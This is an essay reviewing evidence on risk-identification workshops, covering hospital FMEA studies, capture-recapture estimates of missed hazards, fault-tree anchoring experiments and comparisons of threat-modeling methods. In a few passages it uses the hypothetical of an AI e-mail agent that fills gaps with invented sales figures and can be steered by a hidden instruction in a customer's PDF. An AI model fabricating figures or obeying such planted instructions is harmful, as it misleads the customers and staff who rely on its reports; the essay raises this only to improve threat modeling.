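Hospital staff report only a small share of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which the reporting system captured about 6 percent of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records, and another in which voluntary reports captured 1 percent of prescribing errors. A 2019 review by Heideveld‐Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues, *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, describes similar results from 211 operations. Observers in the operating room recorded 65 events per 100 operations, while staff reported 7 on handwritten cards and 1 through the electronic system.

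The small sample is a bigger problem because it isn't random; people report some failures much more readily than others. Physicists and radiographers filed all 38 reports in the radiotherapy study, and doctors filed none, even though the team had been particularly worried about the doctors' part of the process. If an oncologist outlines a tumor slightly wrong, the planners are unlikely to notice, and the center had no routine review by a second oncologist. Such errors could have been common without anyone reporting them. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026), a hospital study from Finland, lists fear of personal consequences, guilt and lack of time among the known reasons for not reporting.

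This bias can affect a workshop's score in either direction. An omitted dose is easy to spot as a gap on a drug chart, so incident reports may exaggerate how much the antibiotic teams missed. But if staff also fail to notice a failure, the reports can't show that the workshop missed it. A few common failures also account for most of the matches. In the radiotherapy study, 18 of the 25 matched incidents came from five failure modes, so a list of those five would have covered almost half of the reported incidents.

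Incident reports also can't show how many of the listed failures were false alarms. The 43 failures that Yang and colleagues found only through the workshop may include some that can't happen, some that safeguards prevented and some that nobody reported. The hospital studies therefore have no measure of precision, which was the easier number to obtain in the student experiments.

### Would another team have made the same list?

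Another way to test a workshop is to run it twice with different people. If both teams find nearly every hazard, their lists should be nearly the same.

The two antibiotic teams worked under closely matched conditions. Each had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. The same two facilitators led the meetings and gave both teams the same first and last step for their flowcharts. The teams drew similar flowcharts, which also agreed with what Shebl saw on the wards. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, and the teams' five highest-ranked failures did not overlap.

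In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared two methods rather than two teams using the same method. They studied a London service in which pharmacists monitor patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and requires regular blood tests. Two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, met on the same day with the same facilitators and the same process map from an earlier study.

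The first group spent two hours on SWIFT, a technique built on what-if questions. For the step "obtain patient list", the facilitators asked what if nobody obtained the list, then asked about the effects. At the end, the group chose the three risks it considered most important.

The second group spent six hours, including lunch, on a form of HFMEA, the healthcare version of FMEA. It looked for ways each step could fail and rated the likelihood and severity of each failure from 1 to 5. The group used a colored grid to convert the two ratings into green, yellow, amber or red. It then used a decision tree to choose which of the amber and red failures needed further analysis.

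SWIFT identified 61 risks and HFMEA identified 72. Two researchers compared the lists and counted full and partial matches. For example, "unaware of patient transport needs" partly matched a broader entry about patients' special requirements. Of the SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match in the HFMEA list and 11 had a partial one. Of the HFMEA risks, 16 had a full match in the SWIFT list and 14 had a partial one. If a partial match counts as half, the HFMEA list covered 37 percent of the SWIFT risks, and the SWIFT list covered 32 percent of the HFMEA risks.

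The groups agreed even less on the gravest risks. The HFMEA group marked 12 risks as red and in need of further analysis. The SWIFT group had no full match for any of them and no match of any kind for seven, including the risk of someone recording the wrong dose. The HFMEA group's extra four hours may explain part of this, but they can't explain why it missed more than half of what the SWIFT group found.

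### Estimating how many risks both workshops missed

The overlap between two lists can also give an estimate of how many risks are on neither. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Suppose a biologist catches 61 fish in a pond, tags them and puts them back. A later catch of 72 fish includes about 23 with tags. That is about 37 percent of the tagged fish, so the second catch probably contained about 37 percent of all the fish, and the pond holds roughly 195.

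Potts and colleagues used a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which corrects a bias in small samples. If n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the overlap, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The overlap is 22.5 risks counted from the SWIFT list and 23 counted from the HFMEA list, because one broad risk can match two narrow ones. With the midpoint, 22.75, the formula gives an estimated total of 62 × 73 / 23.75 − 1, or about 190 risks. Together the workshops found 61 + 72 − 22.75, or about 110 different risks, so by this estimate they missed about 80. Neither workshop alone found much more than a third of the estimated total.

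The two antibiotic teams each listed 50 failures, and 17 appeared on both lists. The same formula gives an estimate of about 144 failures in total. The two lists together contained 83, which is 58 percent of that estimate, the same share as in the warfarin study.

The estimate rests on assumptions that suit fish better than risks:

- *The two searches are independent.* The warfarin groups had the same facilitators and the same mix of professions, so they probably thought of some of the same things for the same reasons. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the two methods drew attention to different kinds of risk, that would have the opposite effect.
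- *All risks are equally easy to find.* In practice, both groups think of the obvious ones and neither thinks of the obscure ones, which again makes the estimate too low.
- *Everything on the lists is a real risk.* A mistaken entry is unlikely to appear on both lists, so it adds to the estimated total without adding to the overlap.
- *One can tell when two entries are the same.* The two researchers agreed only moderately at first. If only full matches count, the total rises to about 260, and if partial matches count as full ones, it falls to about 150.

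The figure of 190 is therefore a rough guide. The finding that two workshops together missed many risks is more reliable, because it holds under all three ways of counting matches.

### Risks outside the map

Both warfarin groups worked from the same map, so neither was likely to list a risk that lay outside it. The estimate of about 80 missing risks therefore leaves out such risks, which turned out to be the most serious omissions.

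The map covered only what the service controlled. Potts and colleagues had other evidence about the service, including investigations of critical incidents, interviews with staff and the minutes of its governance board. The investigations and interviews strongly suggested that the greatest dangers arose when patients moved between organizations, and that communication with family doctors was a particular problem. Participants in both workshops said almost nothing about this. They also largely overlooked how the blood-testing machines were chosen and quality-controlled, and whether the clinic rooms were suitable. Nobody mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, even though the clinics take blood samples all day.

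In one case, a participant raised an important problem, but the format of the exercise kept it off the final list. Earlier work had identified patients' understanding of their treatment as a central safety issue. The HFMEA group began to discuss it, but the topic did not belong to any one step on the map, so the group "parked" it and never came back to it. On this topic, the final list included only a narrower risk, that staff might not make sure a patient understood a new dose.

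The choice of scope also affects how good a workshop looks afterwards. The antibiotic teams considered only adults who received the drugs into a vein, and left out kidney patients and intensive care. Of the trust's 52 incidents, 22 fell outside these limits, according to Shebl's thesis, and 14 of those involved continuous infusions. Shebl and colleagues reasonably excluded the 22 from the comparison, because the teams had never tried to foresee them. But a hospital manager who wanted to know whether the exercise had covered the dangers of these two drugs would want them included.

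Researchers have since applied FMEA to AI systems, and the same problem can arise there. If the map of the e-mail agent in the first section ends when the report leaves the firm, it omits a customer who acts on invented figures. Potts and colleagues recommend checking the scope against past incidents before the workshop. They also suggest recording every issue ruled out of scope and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change.

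### How multiplying scores can bury a grave failure

Even if a workshop finds a failure, the scoring may rank it so low that nobody acts on it. In the lung radiotherapy study, one failure mode was that staff treat the wrong patient. The team gave it 10 for severity but only 2 for occurrence and 2 for detectability, because staff check each patient's identity in two stages and then take an image before treatment. Its risk priority number was 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, which ranked it 31st out of 36. The top-ranked failure mode was coaching patients' breathing when they didn't need it, which can enlarge the area that receives radiation. It scored 5 × 8 × 10 = 400.

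Both antibiotic teams listed a similar failure, in which the wrong patient receives the drug. One team gave it a risk priority number of 12, the lowest of its 50 failures. The other gave it 168, but 34 of that team's 50 failures scored at least that much. If the hospital had addressed every failure scoring 168 or more, it would have addressed three from the first team's list and 34 from the second's.

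The underlying problem is that the scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by another rank has no clear meaning. On the probability scale that Shebl's teams used, a score of 3 stood for 1 event in 15,000 and a score of 8 for 1 in 8. The second probability is almost 1,900 times as high, but the risk priority number is less than three times as high if the other scores stay the same.

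Because the scores are multiplied, the same change in one score can also affect the total more for some failures than for others. Shebl and colleagues compare two failures that both score 192, one as 3 × 8 × 8 and the other as 8 × 3 × 8, with severity as the first factor. One more point of severity adds 64 to the first total and only 24 to the second, so the formula gives more weight to a small increase in severity when the failure is mild than when it is already severe. Doubling the severity score and halving the probability score also leaves the total unchanged.

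The scores that go into the formula can also be far off. One antibiotic team estimated that drug charts would lack monitoring instructions once in 15,000 cases. When Shebl checked 68 charts, 10 lacked the instructions, more than 2,000 times the estimated rate.

The low rank of the wrong-patient failure is defensible if the identity checks work, because a hospital may then do more good by spending its next hour on something else. But the low number depends entirely on them, and a team that looks only at the top of the list may not notice if the checks weaken. Gilmore and Rowbottom propose subtracting 1 from each of the three scores, so that each fits in a single digit, and writing them side by side instead of multiplying them. The wrong-patient failure then becomes 911 and moves into the top four. This method ranks a more severe failure above a slightly milder one, however common the milder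 one is, so they also advise reviewing every failure mode for possible improvements.

Hospitals still multiply. Färlin-Helin and colleagues used the method in 2024 in a children's department, with shorter scales that gave a maximum of 100.

### What a workshop is good for besides the list

People who run these workshops can argue that they produce more than a list of hazards. Potts and colleagues think that making staff more aware of risks may improve safety as much as identifying the hazards does. Everyone in their two groups said that all the participants had contributed. Four of the five people in the HFMEA group said the workshop had changed how they understood the risks in their work, but only one of the five in the SWIFT group did. Participants in Shebl's study valued going through a whole process with colleagues from other professions, many of whom see only their own part of it. The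 flowcharts of the process were also the most reliable product of that study, since both teams and an outside observer arrived at the same main steps.

Good discussions can make people too confident. Nine of the ten participants in the warfarin study believed that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards to patients, but evidence from investigations and interviews pointed to dangers between organizations that neither group had examined. The students in the first STRIDE study were also unaware of how much they had missed, but the warfarin participants were professionals discussing their own work.

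The meetings also take staff away from patients. Färlin-Helin and colleagues received 19 proposals for processes to analyze in six months, and seven were dropped because the participants had no time. The eight analyses that went ahead identified 59 failure modes and led to 52 planned corrective actions, such as sharing information more widely or replacing a type of glass bottle. Few researchers have tried to find out whether such changes make patients safer. Shebl's teams made 65 recommendations, and nobody tested any of them as part of the study.

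## Do the questions widen or narrow what people think of?

A guide word as simple as *no* would have reminded the antibiotic teams in the previous section of omitted doses. The radiotherapy team changed little in a colleague's draft, and its final list left out delays. The draft may have needed few changes, but it may also have made the team think the work was nearly done.

A cue can remind people of something they would have forgotten, or draw their attention away from whatever it leaves out. The second effect is *anchoring*, a word psychologists often use more narrowly for numerical estimates that stay too close to a starting figure.

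Hints can either widen or narrow what people recall in simple memory tests. In 1966, Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone had high-school students learn lists of words grouped into categories. Students who saw the category names again during the test remembered more words than students who didn't. Two years later, Norman Slamecka gave people some of the words from a list as a hint, and they recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who got no hint. A category name is like a guide word or one of STRIDE's six headings, while a word from the list is more like a card that describes a particular attack. If people think of threats the way they recall words, general cues should widen the search and specific examples should narrow it. Finding flaws in a system is much harder than remembering words, so these results are only a reason to look for the same pattern in threat modeling.

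### The car that would not start

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from an experiment that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and the main figures. Participants saw a *fault tree*, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. The failure was a car that would not start. The full tree had six main branches, for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Most of the six listed more specific causes, such as lights left on.

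Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three of the six branches missing. Everyone was told that the main categories probably did not cover all the possibilities. People who noticed the missing causes should have counted those failures under "other".

Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8 percent to "other". The first pruned tree left out the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, which the full-tree group had assigned a total of 39 percent. "Other" should therefore have risen to 46.8 percent, but it rose only to 14 percent.

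| Group | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | What it should have been | Part of the missing share moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

*The last column is calculated from the published averages.*

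On average, the students who saw the first pruned tree answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist. Deleting the three branches from the full-tree answers and scaling up the rest to total 100 percent raises the battery's share from 26.4 to 43.2 percent and that of "other" from 7.8 to 12.8 percent. These students gave the battery 43.2 percent and "other" 14 percent.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, yet on the same pruned tree they moved 41 percent of the missing share to "other", overlooking more than half of the gap. The students moved 16 percent. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gap as the students, which seems a little harsh given those figures. But the difference is uncertain, because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one.

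A second study had the same result. More worryingly, it also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought any kind of failure to start was less likely than people who saw the full tree did. A short list of threats could likewise make a system look safer than it is when a team is deciding whether to release it.

The participants only estimated percentages, and nobody asked them to name more causes. A mechanic who assigned too low a percentage to "other" might have mentioned the ignition at once if someone had asked what was missing. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when people consider a list complete than about how many failures they could find. A workshop team stops looking for failures when it considers its list complete.

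### Why people overlook the gap

Psychologists have disagreed about the cause. The original explanation was *availability*, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. When a branch is missing, people don't think of examples from it, so its causes seem rare. In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same underestimation among professionals judging a problem in their own industry, and concluded that availability was an important cause.

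Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability against two other explanations. The first was *ambiguity*. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system may count a broken starter under "battery" instead of "other". The second was *credibility*. If people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, a small figure for "other" would be a reasonable answer.

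Russo and Kolzow tried to separate these explanations by varying how credible the story behind the tree was, and by observing separately which causes people thought of and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse where the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the underestimation, even though participants had definite ideas about what a credible tree should look like.

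The cause matters for anyone who runs an exercise. If people trust the list too much, the facilitator could warn them that it is incomplete, but if the missing causes don't come to mind, a warning gives them nothing new to think about. Ambiguity is less serious because the failure stays on the list under another name, but it can still lead to the wrong remedy. A team that files prompt injection under "tampering" may try to protect the customer's PDF from alteration, although the customer may have written the hidden instruction.

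### How examples narrow the search

Concrete examples can also restrict people who have to come up with their own ideas. David Jansson and Steven Smith called this *design fixation* in 1991. They asked engineering students to design things such as a car rack for bicycles and a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed half of them an example first. The instructions for the cup ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the example had both. Students who had seen the example were more likely to include these features. Professional engineers also copied features from an example in a separate task.

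Students who saw an example produced about as many designs as those who didn't, so counting the designs would not have revealed the effect. Counting threats could have the same problem. A team that reads a card about stolen passwords might list five ways to steal a password and feel productive, while another team uses the same time to find five unrelated threats.

Warnings can reduce fixation if they are specific. In 2005, Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg found that people copied an example much less when the instructions pointed out its faults and told them to avoid them. A facilitator can't give such specific warnings about missing threats, because nobody in the room knows what they are.

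Past incidents can act as examples too. Slovic and colleagues cite Robert Kates's research on flood-plain residents, who tended to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the upper limit of what they should worry about. A workshop that opens with last year's data breach may likewise produce a list of variations on it.

### Checklists, scenarios and no guidance at all

None of these experiments compared the kinds of cue that software teams use, but Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) came closer in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*. In their experiment, 48 graduate students worked in teams of three to find faults in documents describing what a piece of software should do. Some read without guidance, and some used a checklist of general questions. Others used the *scenario* method, in which each team member followed a different procedure for finding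 one class of fault, such as missing functions.

Students using scenarios found more faults than those using a checklist or reading without guidance. They were better at finding the faults their own scenario covered and no worse at finding others. The checklist gave no advantage over reading without guidance. That result agrees with the KU Leuven experiment, in which students had a catalogue of threats and still missed most of the ones that applied.

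The scenario result is evidence against strong anchoring, because people concentrated on one kind of fault without missing more of the other kinds. But the faults were in the document, where a careful reader could come across them by accident. A data flow diagram doesn't show the attacker, so the analyst has to imagine the attack, and anchoring could be stronger then.

Replications of the experiment have produced conflicting results. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated it with 18 professional developers and reached almost the same conclusions. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, used the original materials with students in Italy and found no advantage for scenarios. They had trouble adapting the materials to students with a different culture and skills, which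 may partly explain their result. The advantage of scenarios is therefore plausible but uncertain.

### Thinking alone before meeting

In the same experiments, Porter and colleagues counted the faults that reviewers first noticed when they met to combine their findings, and the faults that one reviewer had found alone but never reported at the meeting. The two counts were roughly equal, so the meetings brought no net improvement. Lanubile and Visaggio did not find a benefit from meetings either, which makes this result more reliable than the one about scenarios.

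Research on brainstorming gives a likely reason. People who write down ideas separately usually produce more different ideas in total than the same number of people talking together. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced much of the loss to waiting for a turn to speak. They put people in separate rooms and used lights to show when someone else was speaking, so that only one person could speak at a time. These people produced far fewer ideas than people who worked alone without having to wait.

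Having people write alone should also limit anchoring, because the first threat someone mentions becomes a cue for everyone else. If the first speaker brings up stolen passwords, the next two may well stay on that subject. Card games such as Elevation of Privilege have players take turns, so they have both problems unless players take notes before the game starts.

People can find some failure modes only by talking to each other. In the e-mail example, an office worker may know that many customers send crooked scans, while an engineer knows that the agent fills gaps with plausible numbers. Neither has the whole failure mode on their own list. Brainstorming experiments usually ask for ideas that any participant could have had alone, so they may underrate meetings between people with different knowledge. That is a good reason to meet after people have written their separate lists, and to read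 out every item so that none gets lost.

### Starting from the attacker or from the system

Cues also differ in their starting point. An *attack tree* begins with something an attacker wants, such as another customer's sales figures, and branches into ways of getting it. Misuse cases usually begin with what ordinary users do with the system, and the analyst asks how someone could abuse each action.

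*Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification* (Opdahl and Sindre, 2009) reports two experiments, with 28 and 35 participants, in which everyone used both attack trees and misuse cases. Participants found more threats with attack trees. The advantage was larger in the first experiment, where nobody received a ready-made diagram of the system's normal uses, than in the second, where participants did. The materials a team starts with can therefore matter as much as the technique.

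Practitioners did the same kind of task at their own workplace in Karpati, Redda and colleagues' *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014). Attack trees again tended to turn up more threats, but misuse cases led people to more of the threats associated with earlier stages of development. The difference in numbers was not statistically significant, according to Mbaka and Tuma's *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024). Karpati and colleagues recommend using both techniques. A team that used only attack trees would miss some of the threats that only misuse cases tend to bring up.

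The order of the questions has a similar effect. Tuma and colleagues report that the eSTRIDE participants, who considered risk first, found more of the high-priority threats, while those who considered it last found more medium- and low-priority ones and finished early. Putting risk first narrowed the search, which most companies would probably welcome. This narrowing is less useful when nobody knows yet which threats are serious, because a team can only prioritize dangers it already recognizes.

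### STRIDE, Security Cards and imagined attackers

The largest comparison of cue formats comes from the Software Engineering Institute, a research center at Carnegie Mellon University. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes the study, which had more than 250 participants, from beginners to professionals. Teams learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance program or a drone system, then learned another method and applied it to the other system.

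The study covered STRIDE and two less familiar methods. *Security Cards* is a deck from the University of Washington with four kinds of card, which cover harm to people and the attacker's motivations, resources and methods. The cards give topics to think about, and the team works out the specific attacks. In *Persona non Grata*, a team invents an attacker and describes their motives, goals, skills and ways of misusing the system. Mead's example is Mike, a contractor who fails to get a job with a town, steals radio equipment and makes the town's pumps release sewage. A real attack in Australia in 2000 inspired the story.

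The researchers asked professionals to identify types of threat and checked how many of these the teams found. The results come from both Mead's account and Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*.

| Method | Teams in the plotted comparison | Types of threat found | Agreement between teams | False threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Depended on the team | Low | Few |
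| Security Cards | 23 | Almost all, across all teams | Low | Many |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | A limited set | Highest of the three | Few |

The Security Cards seem to have widened the range of threats that teams considered, while imagining an attacker narrowed it. But no method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. The teams using the cards found almost every type of threat between them, which is possible because different teams can find different threats. One might find the attack on the radio link and another the risk of a bribed mechanic.

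Pooling also favors the method with the most teams. If each team has a 10 percent chance of reporting a certain type of threat, whichever method it uses, the chance that at least one of 23 teams reports it is 1 − 0.9²³, or about 91 percent. With 13 teams, it is about 75 percent. Some of the cards' apparent breadth may therefore come from having ten more teams than STRIDE, an advantage that a company running the exercise once with one team would not have.

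The false threats are also hard to interpret. Mead notes that threat types outside the professionals' set may be false positives or merely unusual. A deck designed to encourage unusual ideas will score badly if those ideas are counted as mistakes. Some of them were probably wrong, but we can't tell how many from these results.

Consistency can be misleading too. Teams that imagine an angry former employee are likely to think of similar attacks and miss the same ones. Two Persona non Grata workshops could therefore produce nearly identical lists, and a capture-recapture estimate of the number of missed threats would then be low. For the e-mail agent, both workshops would probably miss invented sales figures, because that failure doesn't involve an attacker.

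The institute later combined the methods in a hybrid that starts with Security Cards to collect many ideas, then drops those for which the team can't describe a plausible attacker or a realistic attack. This is a sensible way to widen a search before narrowing it, but Mead (2021), in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*, reports that a trial on a medium-sized project led to no general conclusions. The institute also had 108 students apply Persona non Grata to the drone system in small teams, and developed a way to merge their answers. Merging should help with threats that only a few teams notice, but it can't add threats that the method leads every team to overlook.

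### Do card games find threats, or just make the work more enjoyable?

No published experiment appears to have compared how many real threats teams find with and without Elevation of Privilege. Its supporters mostly argue that the game gets people to take part and teaches them about security. Those are worthwhile results, especially for a team that would otherwise do no threat modeling.

Participants' opinions of a technique are poor evidence of how many threats they found with it. In Opdahl and Sindre's experiments, participants had similar opinions of attack trees and misuse cases, and how much they liked a technique did not correlate with how well they did with it. An enjoyable session may still be a good sign for the next one, because people who enjoyed themselves are more likely to come back.

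A developer who learns from a card what spoofing is will probably recognize it in later projects. This can be mistaken for success, but the deck's designers already knew about spoofing, and learning it doesn't help the developer find threats outside the deck. The LINDDUN GO session described in the first section can't show whether the cards helped, because it had no comparison group. The results for Security Cards don't answer the question for Elevation of Privilege either, because Security Cards offers broad topics and Elevation of Privilege describes particular attacks.

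The aces in Elevation of Privilege reward players for thinking of threats that aren't in the deck. To test whether the aces work, researchers could give some teams the normal deck, some a deck without aces and some a blank sheet of paper, then count only the real threats that no card describes.

### When a cue widens and when it narrows

Cues usually seem to widen what people think of more than they narrow it, at least for the failures they cover. Scenario readers in the original inspection experiment found more of the faults their instructions described, and four student teams at KU Leuven wrote more detailed login requirements after using STRIDE. The benefit depends on whether people work through the cue. A long checklist may add little, as it did in the inspection experiments, but a short one divided among several people can help.

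Anchoring is most likely when a list looks complete, when it consists of specific examples, or when people see it before they have thought for themselves. The fault-tree experiments show clearly that people can fail to notice that a tidy list is incomplete. It is less clear whether a list makes people find fewer of the failures it omits. Design fixation studies suggest that it does, but the scenario experiment does not support this. A fair test for threat modeling would compare teams with and without a list and score them only on threats the list omits. None of the format comparisons above did this.

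People can also draw on memories of how a familiar system has failed. The mechanics noticed more of what was missing than the students did, probably because they could remember cars with faulty ignitions. With a new kind of system, participants have fewer such memories and will depend more on the cues they are given. Anchoring is therefore a greater concern with an unfamiliar technology, where the available lists are also most likely to be incomplete.

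Widening what people think of can also mislead them. Slovic and colleagues point out that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable. They quote an account of the 1970s debate about recombinant DNA, in which scientists raised hypothetical dangers and the public soon forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. A team that has spent twenty minutes on a card about foreign spies may rank that threat too high, even if spies have little reason to read the firm's market reports.

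### Does it help to ask "anything else?"

The fault tree already included a version of this question. It had a category for all other problems and a written warning that the main branches were probably incomplete, but people still gave the missing causes far too little weight. Russo and Kolzow's findings suggest that this was mainly because the missing causes did not come to mind, and the word "other" does little to help people think of them.

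A facilitator who asks "anything else?" and waits might draw out more failures than a blank line on a form, because people would have time to search their memories and would be naming failures instead of estimating percentages. None of the experiments above tested this. The advantage may be smaller at the end of a long session, when participants are tired and have just spent hours working through somebody else's categories.

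Asking the open question first makes more sense. Everyone writes down what could go wrong before seeing the cards or hearing from colleagues, so the cards can't crowd out ideas already on paper. The team can then use the cards to look for what it missed.

Splitting the question into several specific ones probably also makes it work better. In the original fault-tree study, people considered a branch more important when the researchers split it into two. Slovic and colleagues' list of things that experts tend to overlook offers some useful divisions. One is a single event that disables several safeguards at once, as when a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. Another is how people react to protection. For example, levees make a flood plain feel safe, so more people build there, and floods,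 though rarer, do more damage.

For the e-mail agent, the second of these could become "What will employees stop doing once they trust the reports?" That question is much more likely than "Anything else?" to make someone think of the checks that nobody does anymore.

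## How much depends on who takes part?

A question such as "What will employees stop doing once they trust the reports?" helps only if someone in the session knows the employees. An office manager who has seen colleagues skip checks at the end of a busy quarter can probably answer it quickly, while a visiting security consultant would have to guess.

People can bring expertise in the method, in security or safety generally, or in the particular system and its setting. For the e-mail agent, someone trained in STRIDE would make sure the team considered every data flow, a security specialist would recognize prompt injection, and an office worker would know what customers send. Researchers tend to call any of these people "experts", so two studies that disagree about the value of expertise may have measured different kinds of it.

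### Can a catalogue stand in for a security specialist?

Security specialists are scarce, and many companies would like to give a threat catalogue to the people who already know the system. An experiment with air traffic management professionals seemed to support this approach. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015) reported in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* that non-specialists with a catalogue identified threats of the same quality as security experts without one. Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023) give a fuller account of the experiment in *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* and call the result inconclusive.

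The participants were 15 professionals from several Italian companies. Each worked alone for two days on plans for a remotely operated control tower, where controllers in a distant center watch an airport through cameras and sensors. They all knew the industry and were new to the risk assessment method, so they differed mainly in security knowledge. Of the nine who said they had some security knowledge, four received a threat catalogue and five did not. All six without security knowledge received one. The catalogue was either an air traffic one with 32 threats on 155 pages or a general German one with 621 threats on about 2,500 pages.

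Independent industry experts rated the threats and proposed defenses from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), where 2 meant not specific to the scenario and 4 meant specific to it.

| Group | People | Threats | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge, catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Security knowledge, no catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| No security knowledge, catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

*Average ratings out of 5.*

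The two lower groups did not differ significantly, but with 11 people that is weak evidence that they were equally good. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the non-specialists' threats could have been from about one point worse to a third of a point better. Labunets and colleagues had decided to treat the groups as equivalent only if they could rule out a gap of 0.7 points, and they could not.

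Specialists with a catalogue scored 1.6 points higher on threats than non-specialists with one, so the catalogue clearly did not make the two groups equal. Nobody can tell whether or how much it helped the non-specialists, because all of them had one. The "security experts" may not have been very expert. Only three of the professionals reported any experience with security risk assessment, and none of the three had more than two years.

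The ratings also don't measure recall, the share of applicable threats that a participant found. Labunets and colleagues chose not to count threats because anyone with a catalogue can copy out dozens, whether or not they apply. That is sensible, but a participant could earn a 4 with five well-chosen threats and miss thirty others.

The team ran the same task with 18 students, who worked in pairs and all had a catalogue. The students considered the air traffic catalogue more useful than the general one, but the threats they identified with it were not significantly better. The size of the catalogue still seems to have been a problem for some of the professionals. One professional who worked without a catalogue saw neighbors get "lost in the pages" of the general one and keep returning to the same two or three items.

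### Experts seldom follow the steps

The procedure in threat modeling handbooks is to go through a diagram one element or one connection at a time. Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, observed how 12 security experts who work for or with medical device makers proceed without a prescribed procedure. Each expert thought aloud about two of three invented but realistic devices (an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer) for up to half an hour per device.

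The expert worked through the diagram in order in only 7 of the 24 reviews. In 6, the expert followed a task from start to finish, such as a surgeon moving the robot's arm or a technician installing an update. In the other 11, the experts switched between approaches or had no discernible one, and all 12 experts said they worked this flexibly in their jobs too. The paper's title comes from a participant who felt that the formal process kept people from following promising leads.

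The experts relied heavily on memory. One of them, who knew nothing about surgical robots, immediately asked whether the robot's cart was listening for network connections, because manufacturers tend to leave ports open for updates. Some started with a defense they had used elsewhere and never named the attack it would stop. For instance, only five mentioned elevation of privilege, although all 12 proposed limits on what users could do.

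Other professionals seem to work in much the same way. In *How do professionals assess security risks in practice?*, Harris and Sadok (2023) found that security professionals in Ireland tended to rely on intuition and past experience. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organizations. STRIDE was their most common method, but teams did not necessarily work through its table of elements and categories. Sessions usually ended when the team had covered every element or no new threats came up. Several practitioners thought the choice of method mattered little.

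This doesn't show that experts find more threats by ignoring the steps, because Thompson and colleagues did not measure how many threats the experts missed. There are signs that they missed some. None of the 12 went back to check their analysis for omissions, and only two considered an attack that could harm many patients at once, although the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to analyze that possibility. A short list of cues at the end might have prompted the others to consider it.

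Knowing about security is also different from knowing about safety. The most experienced of the 12 reported being unable to think about both at once and having to switch between them. Half of the group wanted the two kinds of analysis combined, and one warned that specialists in each did not necessarily understand the other. Teams that deploy AI have the same problem, since a security specialist may spot the hidden instruction in a PDF but ignore invented sales figures.

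### Two hours of training in New York

The largest field study took place in 2017 at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018), in *The Battle for New York*, trained 25 of its 67 employees. The 25 averaged almost 15 years of experience in computing and security and knew the city's systems well, but none had applied a threat modeling method before.

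The researchers taught them *center of gravity*, a method from military planning that uses a chain of questions. Participants first state their goal and pick the one asset on which everything else depends. They then ask what that asset does, what it needs, what would cause each need to go unmet, and who or what could be responsible, such as an attacker or a careless colleague. Finally, they write a plan to prevent it.

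Participants had an hour of class and an hour alone with a researcher, in which they applied the questions to their own jobs. The class practiced on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and an invented online shop so that nobody would learn "approved" answers for New York.

Participants took 37 minutes on average to go through the questions and write a plan. Together they proposed 147 defensive measures. They said 33 percent were new, 31 percent improved on something the city already had, and 36 percent were already in place. Twelve of the 25 participants said they had noticed something they had never considered, such as a weakness or a resource their work depended on.

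Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would probably deal with the threats in them, but only 16 were detailed enough to carry out. One analyst, whose key asset was the software that watches office computers for intrusions, wrote little more than that it needed a tested backup and better control of changes. The participants' jobs, education and experience made no significant difference to the leaders' ratings, but the study could hardly have detected a difference with so few people and almost all the ratings favorable.

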